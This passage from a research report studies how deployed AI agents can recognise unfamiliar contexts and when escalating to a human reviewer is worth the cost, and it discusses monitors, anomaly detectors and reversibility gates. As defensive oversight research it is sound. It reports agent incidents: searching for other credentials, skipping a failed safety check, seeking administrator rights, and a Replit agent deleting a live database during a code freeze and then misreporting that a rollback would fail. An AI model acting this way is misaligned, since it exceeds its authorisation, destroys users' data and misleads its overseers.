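Recent work therefore scores an agent's trajectory, which is the record of its steps, including its tool calls and their results. The simplest approach converts each step into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and looks for outlying averages. In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), this achieved an F1 score below 0.70 because averaging diluted the bad steps, much as one or two hijacked calls barely moved Shavit's baselines. Training a model to compare the trajectory with the user's task raised F1 to about 0.82, but it performed poorly on trajectories recorded in other formats.

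*Agent-Sentry* (2026) comes closest to a check on first contact. It blocks any consequential tool call that doesn't fit known legitimate runs, and it records whether each input came from, for example, the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. If the invoice agent had always taken account numbers from the supplier database, a payment using a number from an email would stand out even though the tool and the supplier were familiar. The earlier login-style scores didn't include the source of each input.

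Other detectors learn from examples of faulty runs. *TrajAD* (2026) describes one trained on normal runs that researchers had altered to contain errors. It checks each step after it runs, so it can halt the agent before the next step but can't prevent the faulty one. General-purpose models did poorly at the same task. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a fairly small model trained on 9,809 labelled trajectories beat GPT-5.4, which had no such training, on runs from every agent model tested. The trained model gives one verdict for a whole trajectory, which helps find problems afterwards but comes too late to stop an action such as a payment.

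*Hodoscope* (2026) does not need labelled examples of misbehaviour. It summarises each tool call, leaving out details of the task, and compares how often similar actions appear in different groups of runs. A deployer might use it to compare an agent's first week in a new environment with its usual work. Asking a language model to look for problems is less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. In one case, a model reading an agent's log described the problematic behaviour as "a routine investigation step" until it was given a report describing the issue.

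All these methods have trouble detecting steps an agent leaves out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, and tests a detector that compares each step with successful runs. If the invoice agent didn't ask someone to phone Northfield, every remaining step could look normal.

Trajectory Guard's published scores have the same weakness as TraceAegis's, since Abbasi and colleagues report that attacks made up 45.5% of one test set. Its tests on outside data contained no normal runs, so they could not reveal false alarms. Another detector, Praetor, was tested on normal runs from one collection and attacks from another, so it could have scored well by recognising which collection a run came from, which is far easier than recognising an attack. When researchers do measure false alarms, the rate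 can be high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that flagged two-thirds of harmless activity after being trained on 35,000 synthetic traces.

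## How an agent can tell that a context is new to it

Even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would only compare an input with the model's training data. To decide whether to stop and ask, an agent also needs to know whether a context is new in its deployment. It could state whether the context seems unfamiliar, rely on signals inside its network, or compare several of its own plans or predictions. It could also look the context up in a record of past contacts, the only one of these methods that shows what has happened in the deployment.

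### Looking it up

Before the invoice agent pays Northfield Paper, software can search a record of earlier payments by the type of action and whatever identifies the supplier. The search returns the number of matching payments, the date of the last one and the approval that covered it. If the number is zero, this is a first contact.

The result depends on what identifies the supplier. Names alone are not enough, so the record should also hold account numbers. Suppose the company has paid Northfield for years:

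| Name on the invoice | Account number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield Paper | Northfield's usual one | Familiar supplier |
| Northfield Paper | Not in the record | Northfield changed banks, or the invoice is forged |
| Northfield Packaging | Northfield's usual one | Northfield changed its name |
| Northfeild Paper | Not in the record | A new supplier, or an imitation of Northfield |
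| Northfield Paper | Another supplier's | A mistake or fraud |

An agent that checked only the name would get the second and third rows wrong, treating a possible forgery as familiar and a renamed supplier as new.

For a website, the software can compare host names character by character. This catches a digit 1 in place of the letter l, which a person or a language model may overlook. However, someone else can buy a domain after it expires, so the same host name can later belong to a different owner. A cryptographic key is harder to imitate. SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, stores each server's public key at the first connection and warns the user if the same host name later presents a different key. The warning also appears when an administrator has simply rebuilt the server.

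An identifier can also be too broad or too narrow. If thousands of shops collect money through one payment company's account, an agent that checks its record of account numbers will treat a new shop as familiar. If the identifier includes the invoice number, every payment will look new.

### Why the model needs a record

Apart from some randomness, a language model's output depends on its weights, which training has fixed, and the text in its context window. Suppose the invoice agent starts each job with only its instructions and one invoice. If the first and hundredth invoices are otherwise alike, the weights are the same and nothing in the input shows that the agent has already made 99 payments. The model will therefore answer "Have you paid this supplier before?" in much the same way both times. More training or longer reasoning can't fix this, because the model doesn't have the information.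 An invoice numbered 100 might suggest a long relationship with the supplier, but a forger can put any number on an invoice.

Some agents keep notes between sessions, and these can supply the missing history. But the agent writes the notes itself, and it may leave something out or copy a false claim from a document. For example, it may read "same account as last year" on a forged invoice and record that as a fact.

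The record should therefore be stored outside the agent. The payment software can add an entry when the bank confirms a payment, and let the agent read entries but not edit them. The record can include payments made by other agents and by staff. Fleming and colleagues propose a cryptographic log of each request's goal, permissions, risk and uncertainty. That log could also serve as a record of contacts if recipients and outcomes were added.

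### Asking the model

The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether it recognises something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked models from Google's small open-weight Gemma 2 family whether they were sure they knew a given player, film, city or song. The smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for names about which it had failed to give any correct facts.

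Most research on agents covers how likely an agent is to succeed, which is related to whether its context is new. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 coding tasks to three leading models of the time. For each task, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was successful. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex against an actual success rate of 35%, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro against 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 27%.

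For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than later estimates, though the differences were within the margin of error. In one case, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. This suggests that an agent should state what is unfamiliar before it acts, because finished work can make the task look easy.

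Doubt that arose during a task was less useful, because confidence fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. It fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Claude models did improve. The models were roughly rational in deciding which tasks to attempt, given their estimated chances of success, so the main problem was that those estimates were inaccurate.

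Looking something up can make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, training it to use web search raised its average confidence in those wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On a set of competition maths problems, training it to run code lowered its average confidence from 97% to 87%. A search tends to return something that looks relevant, while code can fail visibly. If the invoice agent searched for Northfield and found a forger's website, it might wrongly become more confident.

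An agent's confidence can also be accurate at each step but wrong for the whole job. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and correctly gives each a 95% chance of success. The whole job succeeds 95% of the time if its errors always occur together, 60% if they are independent, and 50% if no two ever occur in the same job. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports tests of agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

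### Calibrating the whole trajectory

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates an agent's probability of success from its whole trajectory. The method takes the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote, and reduces these probabilities to 48 numbers that describe, for example, how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within a step. A simple statistical model, trained on runs with known outcomes, converts the numbers into a probability of success.

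The table compares this method with the agent's stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trajectory | AUC, stated | AUC, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
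| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest questions, calibration error almost disappeared, but the method was only slightly better at telling successes from failures. A method can get this result by learning that nearly every attempt fails, without learning which few succeed. The method tested here also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and in these tests it scored only finished runs. A score at that point would be too late for a first payment, though the same features could be computed for an unfinished run.

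A developer can also train the agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step according to

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated chance that the whole task will succeed, and Y is 1 if it does and 0 if not. If the true chance is 30%, the agent gets the highest average reward by stating 30%. In a text simulation of household chores, this kind of training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

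For first contacts, recognising difficult tasks early is the more useful skill, though a difficult task is not necessarily a new one.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A model's internal activity can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones even when its answers do not. Ferrando and colleagues found such signals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal representation into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They worked in three steps:

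1. They tested what Gemma 2 could recall about players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.
2. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones.
3. They selected the features that separated the two groups best across all four categories.

One of the selected features was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

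The researchers then tested whether these features could change the model's behaviour. They used steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's internal representation. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

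*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when the model replies to a user, and features for known names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not answer. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport, or sometimes chess.

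These experiments don't establish that a model normally relies on the features. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the Gemma experiment and found that strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. When they set the unknown-name feature near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get interesting effects.

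This matters less for a check that only reads the features. In Che and Li's tests, the known-name feature still separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.87, and the unknown-name feature with an AUC of 0.75. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how concentrated the internal activity of four Polish models was before they began to answer, which separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.95. Yet in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once. Software would therefore have to read the signal directly, which requires access to the model's internals.

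The signal can also mislead. An experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that asking a model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature, although the model knew the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity detected the errors almost perfectly but could hardly predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

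### Knowing a name and having authority

A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. The smallest of Brzezinka's models gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. Lindsey and colleagues show how recognition without knowledge can lead to a false answer. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name, and they suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. The model declined when asked about Josh Batson, who is less famous.

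What a model is authorized to do is even less related to what it recognizes, because authority depends on decisions the user made after training. A coding model can know GitHub well without being allowed to publish there. Northfield Paper may be as unfamiliar to the model as Michael Batkin, even if the company has approved payments to Northfield for ten years.

A familiarity signal could still help with an invoice from a supposedly famous company that does not exist. It would probably not distinguish Northfield from "Northfeild", because both names are likely to be unfamiliar. An agent should never treat a familiarity signal, even a strong one, as permission to act.

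### Disagreement between plans

A deployer can also have the agent produce several plans for the same job and measure how much they differ. Software groups plans with the same meaning, so that different wordings don't count as disagreement, and calculates

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of plans in one group. Suppose three of the agent's five plans pay Northfield now, one phones first and one holds the payment. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

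Brzezinka applied this measure to five sampled answers per athlete. It separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.83, which was worse than the internal signal, and used five times the compute. But it was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of up to 0.87. Disagreement between answers therefore seems to be a better guide to whether the model will be right than to whether a name is new.

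Plans can differ because a job has several good solutions, which causes false alarms. They can also agree and be wrong. For example, five plans based on the same forged invoice could all recommend paying it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted before the work began whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers had them look for problems first, the models agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

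### Surprise at the result

An agent can recognize an unfamiliar context when a result contradicts its prediction. Suppose it enters 03/04 in the second bank's portal, expecting a payment on 3 April, and the confirmation page shows 4 March. The mismatch shows that this portal reads dates differently from the first bank's, even if the agent was confident and all its plans agreed. The agent has to compare the dates on the confirmation page, before the money leaves.

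Agents are poor at reacting to surprises on their own. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in agents' working environments. On one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs in simulated everyday apps, one model saw a command described as returning the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, so these figures are an imperfect measure of what they noticed. Still, more reasoning increased how often agents opened or used the solution on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%, while adding a file-editing tool to coding agents lowered the rate.

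Software should therefore compare the expected result with the actual one. The agent can write down the expected date, amount and recipient before opening the confirmation page, and ordinary code can then check them against the page. This works for results with a few fixed fields but is harder for open-ended work such as research. It can also miss a change with no immediate visible effect, like some of the hidden changes in the terminal tasks of *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026).

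### Combining the signals

An agent could escalate whenever any of these sources suggests novelty, much as Fleming and colleagues escalate when either risk or uncertainty is too high. But each added check adds false alarms. If four independent checks each flag 5% of harmless actions, together they flag about 19%. Averaging the signals instead would be a mistake, because the model's confidence could then cancel out the fact that the company has never paid a given account.

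A better design would let the record decide whether a context is new and use the other signals only to increase scrutiny. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The payment software takes the account number, the supplier's name and the portal's host name from the proposed payment and looks them up. It does this for every payment, so the agent cannot skip the check.
2. If they all match earlier payments to the same supplier through the same portal, the payment goes through the company's ordinary checks. If anything is missing or contradictory, the software marks exactly what is new, such as "known supplier, new account".
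3. For a marked payment, the agent states what it expects to happen, which approval it is relying on and what it is unsure about. The software checks that the approval exists. Stated doubt can lead to stricter review, but stated confidence cannot remove the mark.
4. If the sum is large enough to justify the cost, the software also requests several plans and measures their disagreement. A deployer with access to the model's internals can add a familiarity signal at this point.
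5. Before any payment becomes final, code compares the confirmation page with the agent's predictions. A mismatch stops the payment, even if the record shows hundreds of earlier ones.

The last check covers familiar contexts because they can change. If the first bank changed its form to put the month before the day, the supplier, account and host name would still match the record, and the wrong date on the confirmation page might be the only warning.

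## When a first action is worth an interruption

Software can mark exactly what is new about a payment, but most new suppliers, sites and databases are harmless, and every question takes somebody's time. Whether to ask depends on how much harm asking is likely to prevent and how much time it would take.

### The cost rule

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is harmful, which includes doing something the user never authorised.
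- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any harmless actions the reviewer blocks by mistake.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the deployer pays c, and a harmful action still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when that total is less than p × L, which simplifies to

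p × d × L > c

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay $1,000 to a new supplier, there is a 2% chance that the invoice is forged, and the reviewer catches half of all forgeries. Asking the reviewer saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $10, on average, so the interruption is worthwhile if it costs less than $10.

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates how much the possible answers to a question would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the agent scored 14.14. The best agent that asked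 whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, regardless of whether 1 point or 10 were at stake, scored 11.49.

An action with a low average loss can still carry a small chance of disaster. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore also limits the chance of a loss above a set size. If that chance is too high, the agent is not allowed to proceed, even when acting has a lower average loss than holding back.

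Newness does not appear in the formula, so it can justify a question only by raising p, d or L. It raised p in the earlier invoice example, where a first payment was more than fifty times as likely to be harmful as a later one. It raises L when the agent doesn't know what it is acting on. Suppose an unfamiliar database is 95% likely to be a test copy, where a mistake costs $50, and 5% likely to hold live customer data, where it costs $100,000. The expected loss from a mistake is about $5,050, although the most likely loss is $50.

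Newness can raise or lower d. An accountant who knows the company's suppliers may spot a strange name at once, but may not know what the second bank's portal should look like. Newness can also raise c, because an unfamiliar supplier takes longer to check.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) shows that a check has value only if different results would lead to different decisions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly finds that a question has no information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its next steps. The invoice agent may not know whether a new paper shop delivers in two days or ten, but it has no reason to ask if the company would place the order either way.

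### One week of actions

In an invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, of which 200 are first contacts. Ten actions are harmful, and five of those are first contacts. The table shows how large the loss must be before a question is worth asking, for two values of d. In tests by Anthropic, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic check caught 89%.

| | First contacts | Other actions |
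|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 9,800 |
| Harmful actions | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of harm (p) | 2.5% | about 0.05% |
| Minimum loss if d = 0.136 | 294 × c | 14,400 × c |
| Minimum loss if d = 0.89 | 45 × c | 2,200 × c |

If a question costs $2 of a person's time and the person catches 13.6% of harmful actions, asking about a first contact is worthwhile when more than about $590 is at stake. For a familiar context, the threshold is about $29,000. A $40 order is too small to justify asking, even on first contact.

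A second model would cost much less than a person. If it costs 2 cents per action, including false alarms, and catches 89% of harmful actions, it is worth using on any first contact with more than 90 cents at stake and on any familiar action with more than $44 at stake. The deployer could then have the model check most actions, new or familiar, and use newness mainly to decide when to involve a person.

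The model's check also makes a person's check less valuable. If the model blocks 89% of the harmful first contacts, the chance of harm among those it lets through falls from 2.5% to about 0.28%. A person's check that catches 13.6% of the remaining harmful contacts is then worth $2 only if the loss from such a contact would exceed about $5,200. The two reviewers probably miss some of the same things, which would make the person's check worth even less.

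### Why most alerts are false

A rule that flags every first contact would be wrong in 195 of its 200 alerts in the example week, because harmful actions are rare, as they were among the invoice agent's payments. Catching more of them would barely reduce the share of false alerts. If the rule caught all ten harmful actions and still flagged 195 harmless ones, 95% of its alerts would be false instead of 97.5%. For half of its alerts to be real while it still caught five harmful actions, the rule could flag only five of the 9,990 harmless actions.

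Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects attacks on computers. He imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. A detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would be wrong in a third of its alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. People tend to overlook how rare attacks are and expect most of an accurate detector's alarms to be right, which is the base-rate fallacy.

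Under the cost rule, asking can still be worthwhile even if 39 questions out of 40 find nothing, as long as the fortieth prevents a large enough loss. But false alarms can reduce d. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff respond to false alarms, though he cites research on operators of plants and large ships. He concludes from it that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeats old security lore that a burglar should break in during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will be more lax.

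A reviewer who is asked more questions can therefore catch fewer harmful actions. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the 200 first contacts each week catches 40% of the harmful actions, or two of the five. The company then adds 800 familiar actions, one of them harmful, and the tired reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%. The reviewer now answers five times as many questions but catches an average of only 1.2 of the six harmful actions a week. The cost rule has to include this effect in c, because each extra question makes the others less useful.

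*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting for a second sign of trouble could suit an agent making small, easily reversed edits, but for a bank transfer the second sign would come too late.

### Forecasting the number of prompts

A deployer can estimate how many prompts a novelty rule will produce before switching it on. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good later published, gives the chance that the next contact will be with a context missing from the log:

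chance of a new context ≈ contexts seen exactly once ÷ all contacts

If 20 contexts appear exactly once in a log of 500 contacts, the estimate is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. A contact removed at random would have a context new to the rest of the log only if no other contact shared it, which is true of 20 of the 500 contacts.

At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce about 400 prompts, or more than 13 hours of work at two minutes each. The true number would probably be lower if the agent kept doing the same kind of work, because each new context is new only once. It could be much higher if the agent started a different kind of project. The estimate is also rough when the count is small. If chance had produced 15 or 25 single appearances instead of 20, the forecast would be 3% or 5%.

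The way an agent works can distort the count too. If the invoice agent clicks thirty times during its only visit to a bank portal, the log contains thirty contacts with the portal, so the portal isn't counted as a context that appeared only once. Counting each context once per job fixes this. The deployer can also try several definitions of a context on the same log. A rule based on host names might produce a 4% forecast and one based on full web addresses 18%, so the deployer would know before anyone had to answer a prompt that the finer definition would cause more interruptions.

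If the forecast is more than the reviewers can handle, the deployer could limit the number of questions and reserve them for cases where the most money is at stake. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that had a question limit with a version that estimated the value of each question. When both asked about the same number of questions, the version with value estimates earned 4.5 fewer reward points. Its estimates did not correlate with a judge's ratings of how valuable the questions were. However, they measured how far an answer would narrow down what the user meant, not how much it would improve the result. These findings are a good reason to take p and L from records where possible instead of from the agent's own estimates.

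### The case for ignoring novelty

The main alternative is to ignore novelty and ask only when an action is hard to undo or the stakes are high. Amazon Web Services recommends this in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need a person's approval. The experimental agent in *Magentic-UI* (2025) works similarly. Its developers label file uploads as always irreversible, so the user must approve them, and scrolling as never irreversible. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second model decides whether to ask about each click.

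The cost rule strongly supports this approach. If the company can reverse a mistake for $1, L is about $1, and a $2 question is a waste however unfamiliar the context. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 actions in the example week would appear irreversible, compared with 200 first contacts. Claude classified the calls. Nearly half were for software engineering, so the share may be higher in an accounts department.

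A rule based on reversibility also needs no record of past use, because developers can label a tool before an agent first uses it. The agent cannot change that label simply by using the tool. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner cannot reduce the minimum effort needed to undo an action, because that depends on the tools. A deployer worried about mistakes in unfamiliar contexts might do better to add an undo function than an approval prompt.

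Agents also do damage in familiar contexts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done correct work and were then falsely told they had made a mistake. Some deleted or reversed the work. The researchers added a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced the rate of over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. A check for new contexts would not have flagged these actions, because the agents were damaging work they had just done.

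### Why stakes are hard to judge on first contact

A rule based on stakes still needs an estimate of L, which is least reliable in an unfamiliar context. Anthropic lists honest mistakes about how far an action reaches as one cause of dangerous actions. For example, an agent may mistake a shared resource for one that exists only for testing, or someone else's branch of code for its own. It would then rate the stakes as low, so a rule that relied on its rating would not trigger a question.

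Fixed labels avoid the agent's misjudgement, but people find them hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Labels based on the tool makers' descriptions differed from the drafts for 118 of the 481 tools compared. Sufi then re-rated 148 tools with AI help. Only 75 of these ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were more severe. These differences show that a tool's name and description can leave a lot of room for disagreement, but they don't establish which labels were right, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches.

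Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased what someone else had written since. An agent working on a file for the first time may not know that other people also edit it.

Experience could help a system judge how reversible an action is, and *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that learned this way. Such a system has the least experience to use at a first contact. POLAR instead works out a specific sequence of steps that would undo the action, and a reviewer can inspect those steps before approving the action.

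Waghmare and Sufi's own system treats any tool call it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which makes novelty part of its reversibility rule. Once a session has read data, the system also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since the request itself can carry data.

A replay of 2,158 recorded runs of an older model tested where different rules would have required approval. The action responsible could be identified in 29 successful attacks. A rule covering only high-severity actions would have stopped 9 of these actions for approval, one covering all writes would have stopped 18, and the guard would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard needed only nine more approvals than the rule for writes (1,904 against 1,895). But the guard's list of approved sites was empty in this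 test, so the gain came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. The test therefore doesn't show how well the guard would tell new sites from familiar ones.

A defender of the reversibility rule could accept all of this and treat every action with unknown consequences as irreversible. The agent would then still ask a human before many first contacts, and the two sides would disagree only about actions that are new but clearly easy to undo. I think the defender is right that those don't need an interruption, provided that somebody has tested undoing them.

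### Proceed, probe or ask

A combined rule can use reversibility to judge whether a mistake would matter and novelty to judge how likely one is. Besides proceeding or asking, the rule can let the agent test the context with a smaller, safer action.

| | Familiar context | First contact |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Proceed | Proceed if the request sends no private data outside |
| Easy to undo | Proceed and log | Save the old state, change one item, check the result, then continue |
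| Hard to undo, or unknown | Ask if p × d × L exceeds c | Probe if possible, then ask if p × d × L still exceeds c |

The formula in the bottom row is the same for both columns, but p is higher at first contact, so a much smaller loss justifies a question. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* similarly recommends combining fixed properties of an action, such as its type and target, with live signals, such as its frequency and recent anomalies. It also recommends that ordinary code make the final classification, because text planted in a request could cause a language model to rate it as low-risk.

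A probe should test whatever makes the context risky. Read-only access to an unfamiliar database can show whether it holds real customer records or test entries. A dry run, which many command-line tools offer, lists what a command would change without changing it. If a dry run of a command to delete old files lists 40,000 of them, the agent can stop before deleting any. Before paying a new supplier in full, the company can send $1 and ask during the usual confirmation call whether it arrived.

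Suppose a probe that takes little compute clears 150 of the 200 first contacts in the example week, including one of the five harmful ones. The reviewer then gets 50 questions, four of them about harmful actions. The chance of harm per question rises from 2.5% to 8%, and the minimum loss that justifies a question falls from 294 to 92 times its cost, even with the reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions. The drawback is that the reviewer never sees the harmful action the probe cleared.

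Probes can also do harm or give false reassurance. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may call functions that change something. A small payment proves nothing unless the real supplier confirms it, because a fraudster would also accept $1. As with Yue's inbox, a successful read should not make deletion count as familiar.

### Would a novelty trigger have fired?

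Anthropic's two articles on auto mode describe ten distinct incidents, some in adapted form. The table adds a well-known case from July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database. The classifications are this report's own and rest on short public descriptions, so several are guesses.

"Destination" means a trigger that records only which sites, repositories, databases, clusters and accounts the agent has used. "Detail" means one that also records things like the object, the kind of data, the size of the operation and the command's options.

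| What the agent did or tried to do | Destination | Detail | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete remote branches when asked to "clean up old branches" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upload an engineer's access token to an internal cluster | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Change the structure of a production database | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Search for other credentials after a login error | Probably not | Yes | No |
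| Cancel a job with a name similar to the user's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share a script as a Gist | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Skip a failed safety check when deploying software | No | Yes | Probably |
| Publish a report on a public site after an upload failed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Kill processes across about 2,000 units of a cluster | No | Yes | Yes |
| Request full administrator rights to read billing data | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
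| Delete Replit customer's live database | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The destination trigger would probably have fired in only two of the eleven cases. Most of the agents were working somewhere they already had reason to be, but what they did there was unusual. The detailed trigger does much better, but it would also fire on a lot of harmless work. Every job on a cluster has a new number, for example, so cancelling the right job would look as new as cancelling the wrong one. A record of who started each job would distinguish the two.

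The irreversibility rule catches almost all the incidents, but the comparison favours it because Anthropic chose its examples to show what auto mode blocks, and auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The incidents also can't show how many false alarms either rule would cause. The irreversibility rule's one clear miss is the search for credentials, which only reads files and changes nothing until the agent uses what it finds. A trigger that fires when the agent first opens credential files could have stopped the agent earlier.

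Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr reports that the deletion came after nine days of work and eleven warnings in capital letters. The app's preview and live versions shared a single database, which the company had not realised. Judging by the log, the agent had been using the live database all along, so the deletion was not its first contact with that database. A trigger detailed enough to treat deletion separately would have fired only if the agent had never deleted data there before, and neither account establishes whether it had.

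The agent's queries had unexpectedly returned nothing just before the deletion, so a check that compared results with expectations might have paused it. A software rule requiring approval for any deletion would have been more dependable because it would not have relied on the agent's assessment of the damage. That assessment was also wrong. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

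Replit has since separated the two databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. This also makes a destination trigger much more useful, because any attempt by the agent to reach the production database would now stand out as a first contact. Before the change, experiments and work on live data looked the same in a log.

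## Training agents to ask in unfamiliar situations

A deployer can apply the cost rule with separate software that decides which actions the agent must ask about. Researchers have also studied how an agent could learn to decide for itself when to ask. Much of the theory concerns what a learner can achieve when some mistakes are permanent.

### A mentor and permanent mistakes

Most learning algorithms try many actions and keep what works, which is fine if the agent can recover from its errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart in advance, so trial and error can't guarantee a good result. An agent can do better if it can ask a mentor what to do.

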